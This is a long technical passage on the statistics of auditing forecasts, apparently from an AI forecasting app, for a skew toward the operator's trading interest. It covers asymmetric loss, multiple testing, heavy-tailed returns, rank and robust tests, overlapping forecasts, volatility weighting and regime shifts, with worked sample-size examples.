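Some honest forecasters are biased on purpose because one kind of mistake is worse for them than the other. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied this asymmetric loss in 108 professional forecasters of US output growth. When they assumed that forecasts that were too high and too low were equally bad, the Mincer-Zarnowitz test rejected rationality for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level. When they allowed the losses to differ, the rejection rate was close to the 5% expected by chance. For most forecasters, the estimated loss from predicting too much growth was between one and 2.3 times the loss from predicting too little. They caution that their tests had little power with so few forecasts per person, so some forecasters who passed may still have used information badly.

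In Elliott and colleagues' model, a forecaster who penalizes squared misses on the high side 1.5 times as heavily as those on the low side forecasts too low by one fifth of the average absolute error. For a daily stock forecast that error is about 160 basis points, so the forecasts would be 32 basis points too low, ten times the skew the auditor is looking for. Nearly all of this bias ends up in the intercept. Their algebra shows that when *p* is measured from its average, the bias affects the coefficient on *p* only if the size of the errors differs between the two exposures.

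For example, if the standard deviation is 180 basis points when *p* is +1 and 220 when it is −1, this forecaster aims lower on the more volatile days, and the regression shows a skew of 3.2 basis points toward the operator even though the operator is honest. Elliott and colleagues recommend checking for this by regressing the absolute errors on the same variables. A difference in volatility is much easier to detect than a difference in averages, so the check needs only about 350 days in this example.

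Asymmetric loss can't excuse every bias, because the forecaster may have got the asymmetry from its employer. In a second survey, which recorded where forecasters worked, the test that assumed symmetric loss rejected six of 15 bank forecasters at the 10% level and none of six academics. The samples are tiny, but an auditor should still require the asymmetry to be the same under both exposures, because an asymmetry that reverses with the operator's position is a skew.

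Wishful thinking is even harder to separate from self-interest. Ito (1988), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, used surveys in which 44 Japanese institutions forecast the yen's value against the dollar twice a month. On average, exporters expected the yen to rise 0.8% over the next month, while importers expected it to rise 1.9%. Exporters profit from a weaker yen and importers from a stronger one, so each group's forecasts leaned toward the outcome it wanted. Half the gap between the two groups, the equivalent of *b*, is about 55 basis points.

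Ito called these "wishful expectations" and thought they might be honest mistakes. He couldn't be sure, because an exporter that fooled itself and one that wanted to influence others would give the same answers. Each company's exposure also stayed the same throughout, so a habit that exporters shared for some unrelated reason would produce the same pattern. For any operator, the exposure test can measure *b* but can't establish intent. Evidence of intent has to come from documents, code or how the operator trained the model.

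### Testing many conditions

An auditor may not know which interest the forecasts serve. The operator might have affiliates, funds and large clients, each with its own positions, and the auditor could run the exposure test on each. With 100 such tests at the 5% level, an honest operator would fail about five by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 99.4%.

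The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 tests, the level for each is 0.05%, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.29 standard deviations and multiplies *n* by 2.8. For 1,000 tests, the threshold is 3.89 and the multiplier is 3.6. The required sample size therefore grows slowly with the number of tests, although correcting for just 100 tests increases the data needed from 39 years to 108.

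Those multipliers apply when every test can use all the days. Splitting the days into separate groups requires many more days. If the auditor divides them into ten kinds of market day and tests each kind separately, the correction alone multiplies *n* by 1.9. Each test also has only a tenth of the data, so the audit needs 19 times as many days.

Reporting only the worst group also doesn't reduce the amount of data an auditor needs. *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) compares a forecaster's overall bias with its largest bias in any one market regime, after excluding regimes with too little data. This is useful for finding biases that cancel out, but the largest of several noisy averages is large even for an unbiased forecaster. If an auditor splits one year of an unbiased stock forecaster's errors into two equal regimes, the larger of the two average errors will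 be about 20 basis points in size from chance alone.

The best protection is to name the operator's own exposure as the main condition before seeing any results and test it at the full 5% significance level. The other tests can share a separate allowance for false positives, or their results can serve as leads to check against new data.

### Two power analyses of AI forecasters

Two 2026 papers calculate how many questions it takes to detect small effects in AI forecasts of yes-or-no events. The first, *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), describes a benchmark that compares AI systems' probabilities with prices on the betting market Polymarket. The benchmark scores each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A system's edge is the amount by which its average score beats the market's.

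Their sample-size formula has the same structure as the one for stocks, with the same factor of 6.18 for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. They assume even odds, independent questions and a typical disagreement of 15 percentage points between the system and the market. Detecting an edge of 0.02 then takes 348 predictions, 0.01 takes 1,392, and 0.005 takes 5,567. In their simulation of about 350 predictions per system, three artificial forecasters beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

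The figures depend heavily on how much the system is assumed to disagree with the market. A system that was exactly right and differed from the market by only 10 points would also have an edge of 0.01, but its scores would be less noisy, so about 620 predictions would be enough.

An edge measures accuracy, not skew, but an auditor can also use the stock formula for event probabilities. At even odds, the outcome has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Detecting a skew toward the operator's interest would take about 620 questions if the skew is 5 points, 3,900 if it is 2 points and 15,500 if it is 1 point. Event forecasts are therefore easier to audit than daily stock forecasts when the skew is several percentage points, if the auditor can find hundreds of resolved questions in which the operator had a stake.

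The formula makes it easy to find a mistake in the second analysis. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether people on the forecasting site Metaculus began to follow AI models after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, and measured how far the crowd's forecast moved toward the models' forecasts after allowing for its movement toward the eventual outcome. The estimate was 0.023 with a standard error of 0.025, where 0 means no pull toward the models and 1 means moving all the way to their forecasts.

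This is far from significant, and Spiro rightly warns that the study had only about 23% power to detect an effect of that size. He also says that about 500 questions would give 80% power, but 500 would give only 46%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,300. For 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, the standard error would have to fall from 0.025 to 0.023 / 2.487, or 0.0092. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, that takes 7.3 times as many questions. Rounding in the published figures can't explain the difference, since the most favorable values would still require about 1,200.

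The same paper reports a general optimism, distinct from skew, that was easy to detect. On 568 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated the probability of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. With errors as variable as theirs, about 200 questions are enough to detect an average overestimate of 7 points.

Even the corrected sample size of 1,300 questions is right only if the true influence is 0.023. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true influence could be zero or three times the estimate. It would be better to choose the smallest influence worth detecting and use the pilot study only for its standard error. If the smallest influence worth detecting were 0.05, about 280 questions would be enough.

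## Allowing for heavy-tailed returns

An auditor needs 39 years of data to detect a 5 basis point skew on one stock if her average error roughly follows a normal distribution. If daily returns also did, a stock with a daily standard deviation of 200 basis points would move by more than 1,000 basis points (10%) in a day about once in 6,900 years, but real stocks do so far more often. A single 20% fall shifts a year's average error by about 8 basis points, more than the skew she is looking for.

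### The tail index

The tail index, κ, measures how quickly extreme moves become rarer as they get larger, so a lower index means heavier tails. Far from the center of the distribution, the probability of a move larger than *x* is proportional to 1 / *x*^κ. With κ at 3, moves beyond 20% are one eighth as common as moves beyond 10%.

The index also determines which averages are finite. Variance is an average of squares, so it is finite when κ is above 2. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is finite only when κ is above 4. Below that, an auditor can still calculate kurtosis from her sample, but the result tends to keep growing as she adds data.

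Most estimates of κ for stocks are near 3. Gopikrishnan and Meyer, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, used every trade on three major US markets in 1994 and 1995 and found 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. Those estimates are for short-term price changes, but Pan and Sinha, in *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets*, found about 3 for both one-minute and daily returns on Indian indices. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) describes estimates from other markets as consistently around 3.

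Researchers disagree about whether this is a law. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) argues that it isn't, citing assets with other exponents and a range of 2.5 to 4 among individual stocks. The published exponents collected in *Financial Market Dynamics* (2016) range from about 2 to 7, and the higher ones are mostly for quarterly returns. For an audit of stock forecasts, the exact exponent matters less than whether it is above 2, and nearly all of these estimates are.

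The auditor can estimate κ for her own stock with the Hill estimator. She takes the largest errors, divides each by the threshold they all exceed, averages the logarithms of the results and inverts that average. In ten years of daily data, the largest 2% is about 50 errors. If they give an estimate of 3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.8. That is just enough to support a finite variance, which requires κ to be above 2.

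### Tests on errors and tests on squared errors

When the variance is finite, the average error approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, so the formula *n* = 6.18 × σ² / *b*² still holds. But σ is hard to estimate. A 20% fall in an otherwise typical year raises that year's estimate of σ² by 39%, and *n* by the same proportion. She should estimate σ from as many years as she can.

Stock forecast errors have a tail index of about 3. Squaring them halves the index to about 1.5, so squared errors have an infinite variance. An auditor who compared average squared errors on selling and buying days would have no reliable standard error for the difference. Absolute errors keep the index of about 3 and have a finite variance, so they are a safer way to check whether volatility differs between selling and buying days.

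Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, measured how badly a standard test can fail when the variance is infinite. The Diebold-Mariano test compares two forecasters by averaging the daily difference in their losses, such as their squared errors, and dividing the average by its standard error. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the simulations the true average difference was zero, so a sound test would reject about 5% of the time. These are the rejection rates with 10,000 observations:

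| Tail index of the differences | Diebold-Mariano, extremes balanced | Diebold-Mariano, 90% of extremes positive | Subsampling, 90% of extremes positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.5% | 71.0% | 31.2% |
| 1.3 | 4.2% | 34.3% | 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 5.0% | 16.2% | 5.6% |
| 1.9 | 6.3% | 6.2% | 3.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that a 5% test can reject a true null hypothesis up to 70% of the time, comes from a very low tail index together with lopsided extremes. The row for a tail index of 1.5 applies to squared errors of stock forecasts. Many comparisons of return forecasts avoid the problem entirely, because when two forecasters predict the same return, the squared return cancels out of the difference between their squared errors. If the forecasts are small, what remains has the same tail index as the return. Comparisons of volatility forecasts don't avoid the problem, because their target is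 itself built from squared returns.

Lopsided extremes cause false rejections because samples often miss them. Suppose an insurer earns $1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $999 on the other, so that its true average profit is zero. In 61% of samples of 500 days, the loss never happens. The average is then exactly $1 with a standard error of zero, and the insurer looks certain to make money. When the loss does happen, it inflates the standard error along with the average, so the test rarely rejects in the opposite direction. A long enough sample prevents these false rejections for the insurer because its loss has a maximum size. When the variance is infinite, even a long sample misses rarer and larger extremes. With a tail index of 1.1, the rejection rate was still 71% at 100,000 observations.

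The exposure test is partly protected from heavy tails because a crash counts as a miss in the operator's favor when *p* is +1 and against it when *p* is −1. If the operator sells half the time, its extreme misses balance out even if all of the stock's extreme moves are crashes. If it sells on 90% of days, about 90% of the crashes count in its favor, the same imbalance as in the simulations. With a tail index near 3, the distortion should be modest, but it is largest in short samples.

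### Subsampling

Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, which takes the test's thresholds from the data instead of from the normal distribution. For a sample of 9,892 days, the auditor divides the sum of the signed misses by the square root of the sum of their squares. She then repeats this calculation for each of the 9,744 overlapping runs of 149 consecutive days (1.5 × √*n*). The value that only 5% of the runs exceed replaces the normal threshold of 1.645. Because the short runs come from the same distribution as the whole sample, the threshold adapts to heavy or lopsided tails, and she doesn't need to estimate the tail index.

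When she applies this to a small skew, the runs contain the skew too, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to about 1.95 and cuts the power from 80% to about 70%. She can avoid this with the paper's method for confidence intervals, which subtracts the overall average from each day's value before calculating the thresholds.

Subsampling reduces the distortion but doesn't always remove it, as the 31.2% in the table shows. If the tail index is below 1, there is no average to test. For distributions with an index of 3 or more, the researchers found that subsampling had about the same power as the Diebold-Mariano test, especially in large samples, so an audit of stock forecasts can use it as a precaution with little loss of power.

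Allowing for heavy tails can change the conclusion when the tails are heavy enough. One paper compared ten methods of forecasting the risk of large daily losses on the Korean won, using 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. A model of changing volatility beat all nine others by the Diebold-Mariano test. In its comparison with a simple forecast from the past 500 days of returns, the differences in forecast loss had a tail index of about 1.5, and 86% of the largest differences had the same sign. Subsampling, which allows for heavy tails, put the significance threshold for that comparison at −6.29 instead of the usual −1.96, so the model's statistic of −5.23 was not significant. Its advantage over the other two simple forecasts of this kind was not significant either.

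### Minimum track record length

Fund investors similarly want to know how long a good record must be before it counts as evidence of skill. They usually measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that this is the t-statistic up to scaling. The skew divided by the noise, *b*/σ, is therefore a Sharpe ratio for the operator's misses. A skew of 10 basis points gives a daily ratio of 0.05, or about 0.8 annualized.

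Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out the record length at which an observed ratio becomes significant, now called the minimum track record length. For an observed ratio *S*, a benchmark of zero and a one-sided 5% test, it is

*n* = 1 + [1 − skewness × *S* + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × *S*²] × (1.645 / *S*)²

The terms in square brackets allow for non-normal returns, and they can matter a lot for a fund. In *Sharpe Ratio Practice Note*, Deng, Dulaney and McCann (2012) describe an investment with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.444, skewness of −1.2 and kurtosis of 9.4. Using a stricter threshold of 1.96, they find it needs 39 months of data. With normal returns and the same ratio and threshold, 23 months would be enough.

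For a small skew these terms almost vanish, because each is multiplied by *S* or its square. When *S* is 0.05, the kurtosis term changes *n* by 0.6% if kurtosis is 10, and by only 6% even if the sample kurtosis is 100. A skewness of −1 would add 5%, but balanced buying and selling days bring the skewness of the signed misses close to zero. With a tail index of 3 the true kurtosis is infinite, so the correction has no firm basis. The exposure test doesn't depend on the correction, because it checks only whether the average is zero, which requires only a finite variance.

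Bailey and López de Prado also advise reporting results at the highest frequency at which they are still independent. In the tables in López de Prado's *The Sharp Razor*, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 takes 2.7 years to establish with normally distributed daily returns and 2.9 years with monthly ones. With skewness of −0.72 and kurtosis of 5.78, the monthly figure rises to 3.6 years. An auditor with daily errors shouldn't add them up into months before testing.

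The formula's main defect for planning an audit is that it ignores statistical power. For a ratio of 0.05 it gives (1.645 / 0.05)², or 1,082 days, before the small corrections. At that length, an observed ratio of 0.05 is only just significant. If the true ratio is 0.05, the observed ratio will fall below it half the time, so the audit has 50% power. An audit with 80% power needs 2,473 days.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) still sets the minimum length by the confidence level alone, which is reasonable for grading an existing record but not for deciding how much data to collect. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists ignoring power and minimum sample length among five recurring mistakes. It also derives an approximation for returns that are non-normal and correlated over time. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy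 Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) covers returns whose large moves come in clusters.

### Getting more from ordinary days

Heavy tails can make a skew easier to detect if the auditor uses a different test. The Student *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a convenient model of daily surprises because its tail index is 3. When it is scaled to a standard deviation of 200 basis points, half of all surprises are smaller than 88 basis points, compared with 135 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. A few extreme days account for much of the variance, so surprises on ordinary days are smaller and a small shift stands out more.

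The sign test counts how often the forecast missed in the operator's favor, ignoring the size of each miss. If the operator is honest and surprises are symmetric, this happens on half the days. A skew of 5 basis points raises the share to 51.6% under the Student distribution and to 51.0% under the normal one.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test keeps some information about the size of each miss. It ranks the misses from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of those that favored the operator. The largest miss gets the top rank whether it was 1,000 basis points or 5,000, so a single crash can't dominate the result.

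The best possible test for this distribution gives a miss of *x* a weight of *x* / (σ² + *x*²). A miss of 200 basis points has the most influence. Influence declines beyond that, and a miss of 2,000 basis points counts exactly as much as one of 20.

Statisticians compare such tests by their efficiency, the number of days the mean test needs divided by the number the other test needs, when the skew is small. Efficiency translates directly into waiting time for a skew of 5 basis points:

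| Test | Efficiency under Student *t* | Years under Student *t* | Years under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 39 | 39 |
| Sign | 1.62 | 24 | 62 |
| Wilcoxon | 1.90 | 21 | 41 |
| Best for the distribution | 2.0 | 20 | 39 |

A trimmed mean that drops the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the misses has an efficiency of 1.86, close to Wilcoxon's. The Wilcoxon test is the most attractive of these because it nearly halves the time needed if tails are heavy and adds only two years if they are not. Even so, an auditor looking for a skew of 3 basis points on one stock would need 57 years.

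### What rank tests can miss

These tests need less data, but they no longer measure the average. The sign test measures how far the median is from zero, and the median differs from the mean when surprises are asymmetric. Suppose a stock's surprises center on +20 basis points on 99 days out of 100 and on -1,980 on the other day, so that they average zero. If the operator is always buying, honest forecasts will typically miss by 20 basis points in its favor, and the sign test will falsely detect a skew. If the operator is always selling, the typical miss will be 20 basis points against it, which would hide a real skew of 5 basis points in its favor.

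These errors cancel when the operator has equal numbers of buying and selling days and chooses sides independently of the surprises. When the numbers differ, the auditor can use a version of the Wilcoxon test that compares forecast errors on selling days with those on buying days, because the asymmetry affects both groups equally. If the operator never changes sides, the auditor has no second group and should rely on the mean error, though, as noted earlier, she can't separate a skew from general optimism.

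Rank tests can also miss a skew that sits in a few extreme forecasts. An operator might leave most forecasts alone and exaggerate only around earnings announcements, when customers expect large moves. Each row below has the same average skew of 5 basis points and the same Student surprises:

| How the operator spreads the skew | Mean test (years) | Sign test (years) | Wilcoxon test (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
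| 5 basis points every day | 39 | 24 | 21 |
| 250 basis points on one day in 50 | 40 | 79 | 37 |
| 1,000 basis points on one day in 200 | 44 | 988 | 332 |

Once a forecast is exaggerated enough that it will almost certainly miss in the operator's favor, exaggerating it further adds almost nothing to the sign test's count, but the full size of the exaggeration still enters the average used in the mean test.

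The concentrated skews also do more harm to customers who follow the forecasts. By the earlier loss formula, a skew of 250 basis points on one day in 50 costs them 50 times as much as a skew of 5 basis points every day. The formula exaggerates the difference, since following a forecast that high would mean buying stock worth more than 12 times their wealth, but the concentrated skew still costs them more. Dropping extreme days from an audit can therefore remove the days that hurt customers most.

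A sensible compromise is to run both the mean test and the Wilcoxon test, each at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of wrongly accusing an honest operator to at most 5%. The Wilcoxon test then needs 26 years of data to detect an evenly spread skew of 5 basis points, still much less than the 39 years needed by the mean test alone at the 5% level. The mean test also checks for concentrated skews, although it needs about 50 years of data at the 2.5% level.

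### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Two other methods limit the influence of extreme days while still estimating the mean. Median-of-means divides the days into groups, averages the signed misses within each group and takes the median of those averages. With 9,892 days, the auditor might use 21 groups of 471. A 20% crash shifts one group's average by about 4 basis points and barely moves the median. But each group contains about nine of the days on which the operator adds 250 basis points, so the skew still raises nearly all the averages.

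The size of the groups determines what she measures. The estimate is the median if each group contains a single day, and the mean if one group contains all the days. Groups large enough to have roughly normal averages keep the estimate close to the mean, but taking the median of many such averages requires up to 57% more days than the mean test, or 62 years for a skew of 5 basis points.

Catoni's estimator shrinks large misses gradually instead of grouping them. Its estimate is the center at which the shrunken deviations sum to zero. A deviation *x* above the center counts as log(1 + *ax* + (*ax*)²/2) / *a*, and an equal deviation below it counts as the negative of that amount. The constant *a* gets smaller as the sample grows, so the method shrinks less when there is enough ordinary data to dilute an extreme. With the standard setting for a 5% error rate, a miss of 2,000 basis points would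 count as about 1,700 in a one-year audit and 1,983 in a 39-year audit.

In a long audit, Catoni's estimator is therefore almost the same as the mean and has none of the Wilcoxon test's gain in efficiency. Its advantage is that an auditor who knows an upper limit on the variance can calculate a threshold that keeps the false accusation rate at or below 5% for any distribution within that limit, without assuming that the average is normally distributed.

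### Why every audit needs a tail assumption

The test needs some such limit on the tails. In 1956, R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that without one, a valid test of a mean has no useful power. If a test flags at most 5% of honest operators under every distribution of misses with a finite mean, it also flags at most 5% of skewed ones, however large the skew and however long the audit.

The proof constructs an honest operator that looks just like a skewed one. The skewed operator's misses average 5 basis points in its favor. The honest operator's misses are identical except that, on one day in a million, the stock rises 500-fold while the operator is selling. The forecast then misses by about 5,000,000 basis points against the operator, which brings its true average back to zero. In a 39-year audit there is a 99% chance that no such day occurs, and the two operators' data are then identical.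 A test that flags the skewed operator 80% of the time must therefore flag the honest one at least 79% of the time. By making the offsetting day rarer and larger, we can make the two operators as hard to tell apart as we like in an audit of any length.

An auditor can reasonably dismiss a 500-fold daily rise in a large company's stock, but only by making an assumption about the world. Data can't rule out such a rise, because an event that hasn't happened doesn't appear in the sample. Assuming finite variance isn't enough, because the honest operator in this example already has finite variance. The auditor also needs to specify how large the variance could be.

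She needs more data if she makes weaker assumptions. Detecting a 5 basis point skew takes 39 years of data if the standard deviation is 200 basis points and the average is close enough to normal for the usual thresholds to work. If she assumes only that the standard deviation is at most 200 basis points, she needs about 257 years for the mean test with thresholds from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given variance, or about 120 years with Catoni's estimator. Her report should state the limit she used, such as "a standard deviation of at most 200 basis points", and whether she also assumed the average was approximately normal.

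## Allowing for autocorrelation, changing volatility and regime shifts

The estimate of 39 years to detect a 5 basis point skew on one stock assumes that each day's miss is independent. When misses are correlated, ten years of daily forecasts can provide far less information than 2,520 independent observations. The market may also change during the audit, and the operator may skew its forecasts only some of the time.

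### Exposure times error

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. The auditor averages signed misses, which are exposure times error, so the autocorrelation of returns alone can mislead her. If the operator chooses sides independently of the surprises, the correlation ρ(*j*) between signed misses *j* days apart is

ρ(*j*) = average of (*p* today × *p* *j* days earlier) × autocorrelation of the surprises at *j* days

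The auditor loses information only when exposures and surprises both persist, because the product is zero if either factor is zero. An operator that sells every day for ten years causes no problem if the surprises are independent, nor do persistent surprises if the operator picks its side each morning by tossing a coin.

To see how much she loses, consider the variance of a sum of *n* misses. It equals *n* times the variance of one miss, plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are *n* − *j* pairs that lie *j* days apart, which is close to *n* when the audit is long. The average is therefore as noisy as an average of this many independent misses:

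effective sample size = *n* / (1 + 2 × [ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …])

For forecasts one day ahead, the correction is usually small. A model can use yesterday's error when making today's forecast, so if the model is honest and competent, one error doesn't help predict the next. Suppose a weaker model's errors have an autocorrelation of 0.05 that fades geometrically, and the operator never changes sides. The denominator is then 1.05 / 0.95, or 1.11, and the data needed rises from 39 years to 43.

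### Forecasts that overlap

The correction is much larger if the app forecasts the return over the next 20 trading days and publishes a new forecast every day. Today's error and tomorrow's share 19 of their 20 daily surprises, so their correlation is 0.95. Errors *j* days apart have a correlation of 1 − *j*/20, which reaches zero at 20 days. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) explains that the error of an honest forecast is the sum of all the revisions that new information would justify before the outcome. Each revision is unpredictable, so two errors are correlated only if they share revisions.

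The 19 correlations add up to 9.5. If the operator's exposure is steady, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 9.5 = 20, and ten years of daily forecasts carry about as much information as 126 independent observations, which is also the number of non-overlapping 20-day periods in ten years. The minimum detectable skew is 198 basis points per forecast. This is 9.9 basis points per day, the same as for ten years of one-day forecasts.

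An auditor who treated all 2,520 forecasts as independent would underestimate the noise in her average by a factor of 4.5 and accuse 36% of honest operators instead of 5%. If the operator's exposure is steady, she could keep only every twentieth forecast and lose almost no information. If the operator switches sides on about one day in 20, the full set carries as much information as 227 independent observations, and keeping only every twentieth forecast would lose nearly half of it.

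### Estimating the long-run variance

The auditor usually has to estimate the autocorrelations. The long-run variance, which is the variance of one miss multiplied by the denominator above, replaces σ² in the sample-size formula. A common estimate of it adds up the sample autocovariances with weights that fall linearly from 1 at lag zero to 0 at a chosen number of days, called the bandwidth.

A bandwidth that is too short leaves out some of the dependence. A standard rule from Newey and West sets the bandwidth at 4 × (*n*/100)^(2/9), which is 9 days for 2,520 forecasts. For the 20-day forecasts with steady exposure, the estimate would average 7.7 times the variance of one miss instead of the true 20, so about 15% of honest operators would fail a test meant to fail only 5% of them.

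A longer bandwidth includes more of the dependence but makes the estimate noisier. In some samples the estimate is much too low by chance, so an ordinary average looks significant. Fixed-smoothing methods keep the longer bandwidth and raise the test's thresholds to allow for this noise. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes a software package that implements several of them. The main one uses a bandwidth of 1.3 × √*n*. With 2,520 forecasts, the bandwidth is 66 days and the threshold for a two-sided 5% test rises only from 1.96 to 2.04. With 75 forecasts, the bandwidth is 12 and the threshold is 2.44.

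They simulated 5% tests on pairs of equally accurate forecasters. These are the rejection rates when the forecasts looked 12 periods ahead:

| Method | 75 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano test | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Short bandwidth, normal thresholds | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Long bandwidth, normal thresholds | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Long bandwidth, fixed-smoothing thresholds | 5.2% | 3.8% |
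| Cosine method | 4.5% | 3.6% |

In the smaller sample, lengthening the bandwidth barely helped without also raising the thresholds. The cosine method, another form of fixed smoothing, measures how strongly the series moves with each of a set of slow waves, then averages the squared results to estimate the long-run variance. After adjusting every method to reject exactly 5% of the time when the forecasters were equal, Shin and Schor found that fixed smoothing detected real differences about as often as the older methods, or more often.

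The choice of method can determine whether a difference in real forecasts counts as significant. Over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, professional forecasts of US output growth in the current quarter had smaller squared errors than a simple no-change forecast. The difference was significant under three older versions of the test but not under four newer methods. One of the older versions gave a statistic of 2.24, which was significant, while the main fixed-smoothing test gave 2.26, which was not, because its threshold for so few quarters is 2.64.

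The package's functions are meant for differences in forecast loss, but they can test whether any series of numbers averages zero, so an auditor can use them on her signed misses. The tests are two-sided, so a result in the operator's favor that is significant at the 10% level corresponds to her one-sided 5% test.

She could also avoid estimating the autocorrelations by using a method in Shin and Schor that splits the record into blocks, averages each block and runs an ordinary *t*-test on those averages. With ten yearly averages, the one-sided threshold is 1.83. The test allows for dependence within a year but requires the years to be nearly independent of each other. It loses power when there are few blocks. In simulations with 1,000 one-step forecasts, it detected a real difference 71% of the time with ten blocks and 19% with two, compared with 81% for the main fixed-smoothing test.

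### When dependence is too strong to correct

Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that even fixed smoothing breaks down when a series changes very slowly relative to the length of the sample. They simulated 100 forecasts from two forecasters, one of whom used a helpful predictor while the other ignored it. The persistence of the predictor is the correlation between its value in one period and the next. These are the rejection rates of a two-sided 5% Diebold-Mariano test with fixed-smoothing thresholds:

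| Persistence | Forecasters equally accurate | One forecaster better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.95 | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| 0.99 | 64.5% | 64.1% |

At a persistence of 0.85, the test rejected more often when there was no skew. At 0.99 it rejected in almost two thirds of samples with or without a skew, so a rejection was no evidence of one. Dependence causes the false rejections in the middle column but only part of the loss of power, because the noise in each observation also nearly triples between the first row and the fourth.

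This danger is remote for an audit of one-day forecasts but real for an audit of one-year forecasts published daily, where neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.996 and ten years hold only about ten independent observations. Coroneo and Iacone suggest starting with a unit root test, which checks whether shocks to the series fade or last indefinitely. If the test can't rule out lasting shocks, the auditor should treat any finding with suspicion, including one of no skew.

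### Weighting quiet days more heavily

Volatility rises and falls in long stretches. One turbulent day tends to follow another, but the forecast may miss in the opposite direction, so these stretches don't by themselves make signed misses autocorrelated. They do make some days much more informative than others, and a plain average weights every day equally.

Suppose the standard deviation of surprises is 100 basis points on 80% of days and 300 on the rest. The average variance is 0.8 × 100² + 0.2 × 300², or 26,000, and an auditor using the plain average of signed misses needs 6,430 days to detect a skew of 5 basis points. If she weights each signed miss by one divided by that day's variance, a quiet day counts nine times as much as a turbulent one, and she needs 3,008 days, fewer by a factor of 2.1. For a stock with the same pattern and an overall standard deviation of 200 basis points, the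 39 years fall to about 18.

She has to set the weights from information available before each day's return. If she used the day's own move, she would give less weight to every large miss, including those partly caused by a large skew. How much the weighting reduces the required sample therefore depends on how well she can predict volatility. If she flags a fifth of the days as turbulent and three quarters of the flags are right, the required sample falls by a factor of 1.46. If only half are right, it falls by a factor of 1.14.

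This saving overlaps with the one from the Wilcoxon test. A mixture of quiet and turbulent days has heavy tails even if the surprises on each kind of day are normally distributed, and in this example its kurtosis is 7.5. Once the auditor divides each miss by a good prediction of its volatility, less of the heavy tail remains and the Wilcoxon test saves less, so multiplying the two savings together would overstate the total.

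Weighting works badly if the operator skews its forecasts mainly in turbulent markets, when its shares are hardest to sell. The German banks' behavior after Lehman Brothers failed suggests it might. If an operator adds 25 basis points on turbulent days and nothing on quiet ones, its average skew is 5 basis points, but the weighted estimate is only 0.7. The auditor should also run an unweighted test and split the 5% significance level between the two tests.

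### Honest errors after a break

A regime shift is a lasting change in the mean, volatility or predictability of returns. After a shift in the mean, even a good model needs time to learn the new mean, and its errors tend to have the same sign until it does. If the operator stays on one side of the market throughout that period, those errors look like a skew.

For example, suppose the honest expectation for a stock drops from +4 basis points a day to −4, and the model's forecast closes 1% of the remaining gap each day. Over the first year, its forecasts are too high by an average of 2.9 basis points. If the brokerage is selling all year, this error looks like a skew of nearly the 3 basis points the auditor is looking for. If the brokerage is buying, the same error could hide a real skew of that size.

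The model may be unable to learn faster without overreacting to noise. Detecting an 8 basis point change from returns alone takes about 15 years, so a model that adjusted after every bad month would mostly be reacting to noise. If it closes only 0.1% of the gap each day, its forecasts are too high by an average of 2.9 basis points over ten years. The chance of falsely accusing an honest operator then rises from 5% to 18%. In a one-year audit with the faster model, the chance is 8%, because the error is small relative to the noise. In audits with less noise, the same error is more likely to lead to a false accusation.

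US inflation forecasts show how long such errors can last. In *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) found that Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters predicted too little inflation in the 1970s, when oil shocks repeatedly pushed up prices, and generally too much in the 1980s and 1990s. The later errors may have occurred because monetary policy turned out tougher than forecasters had assumed. They caution that forecasters can look irrational while learning about a new regime, since at first they can't tell a lasting change from an outlier.

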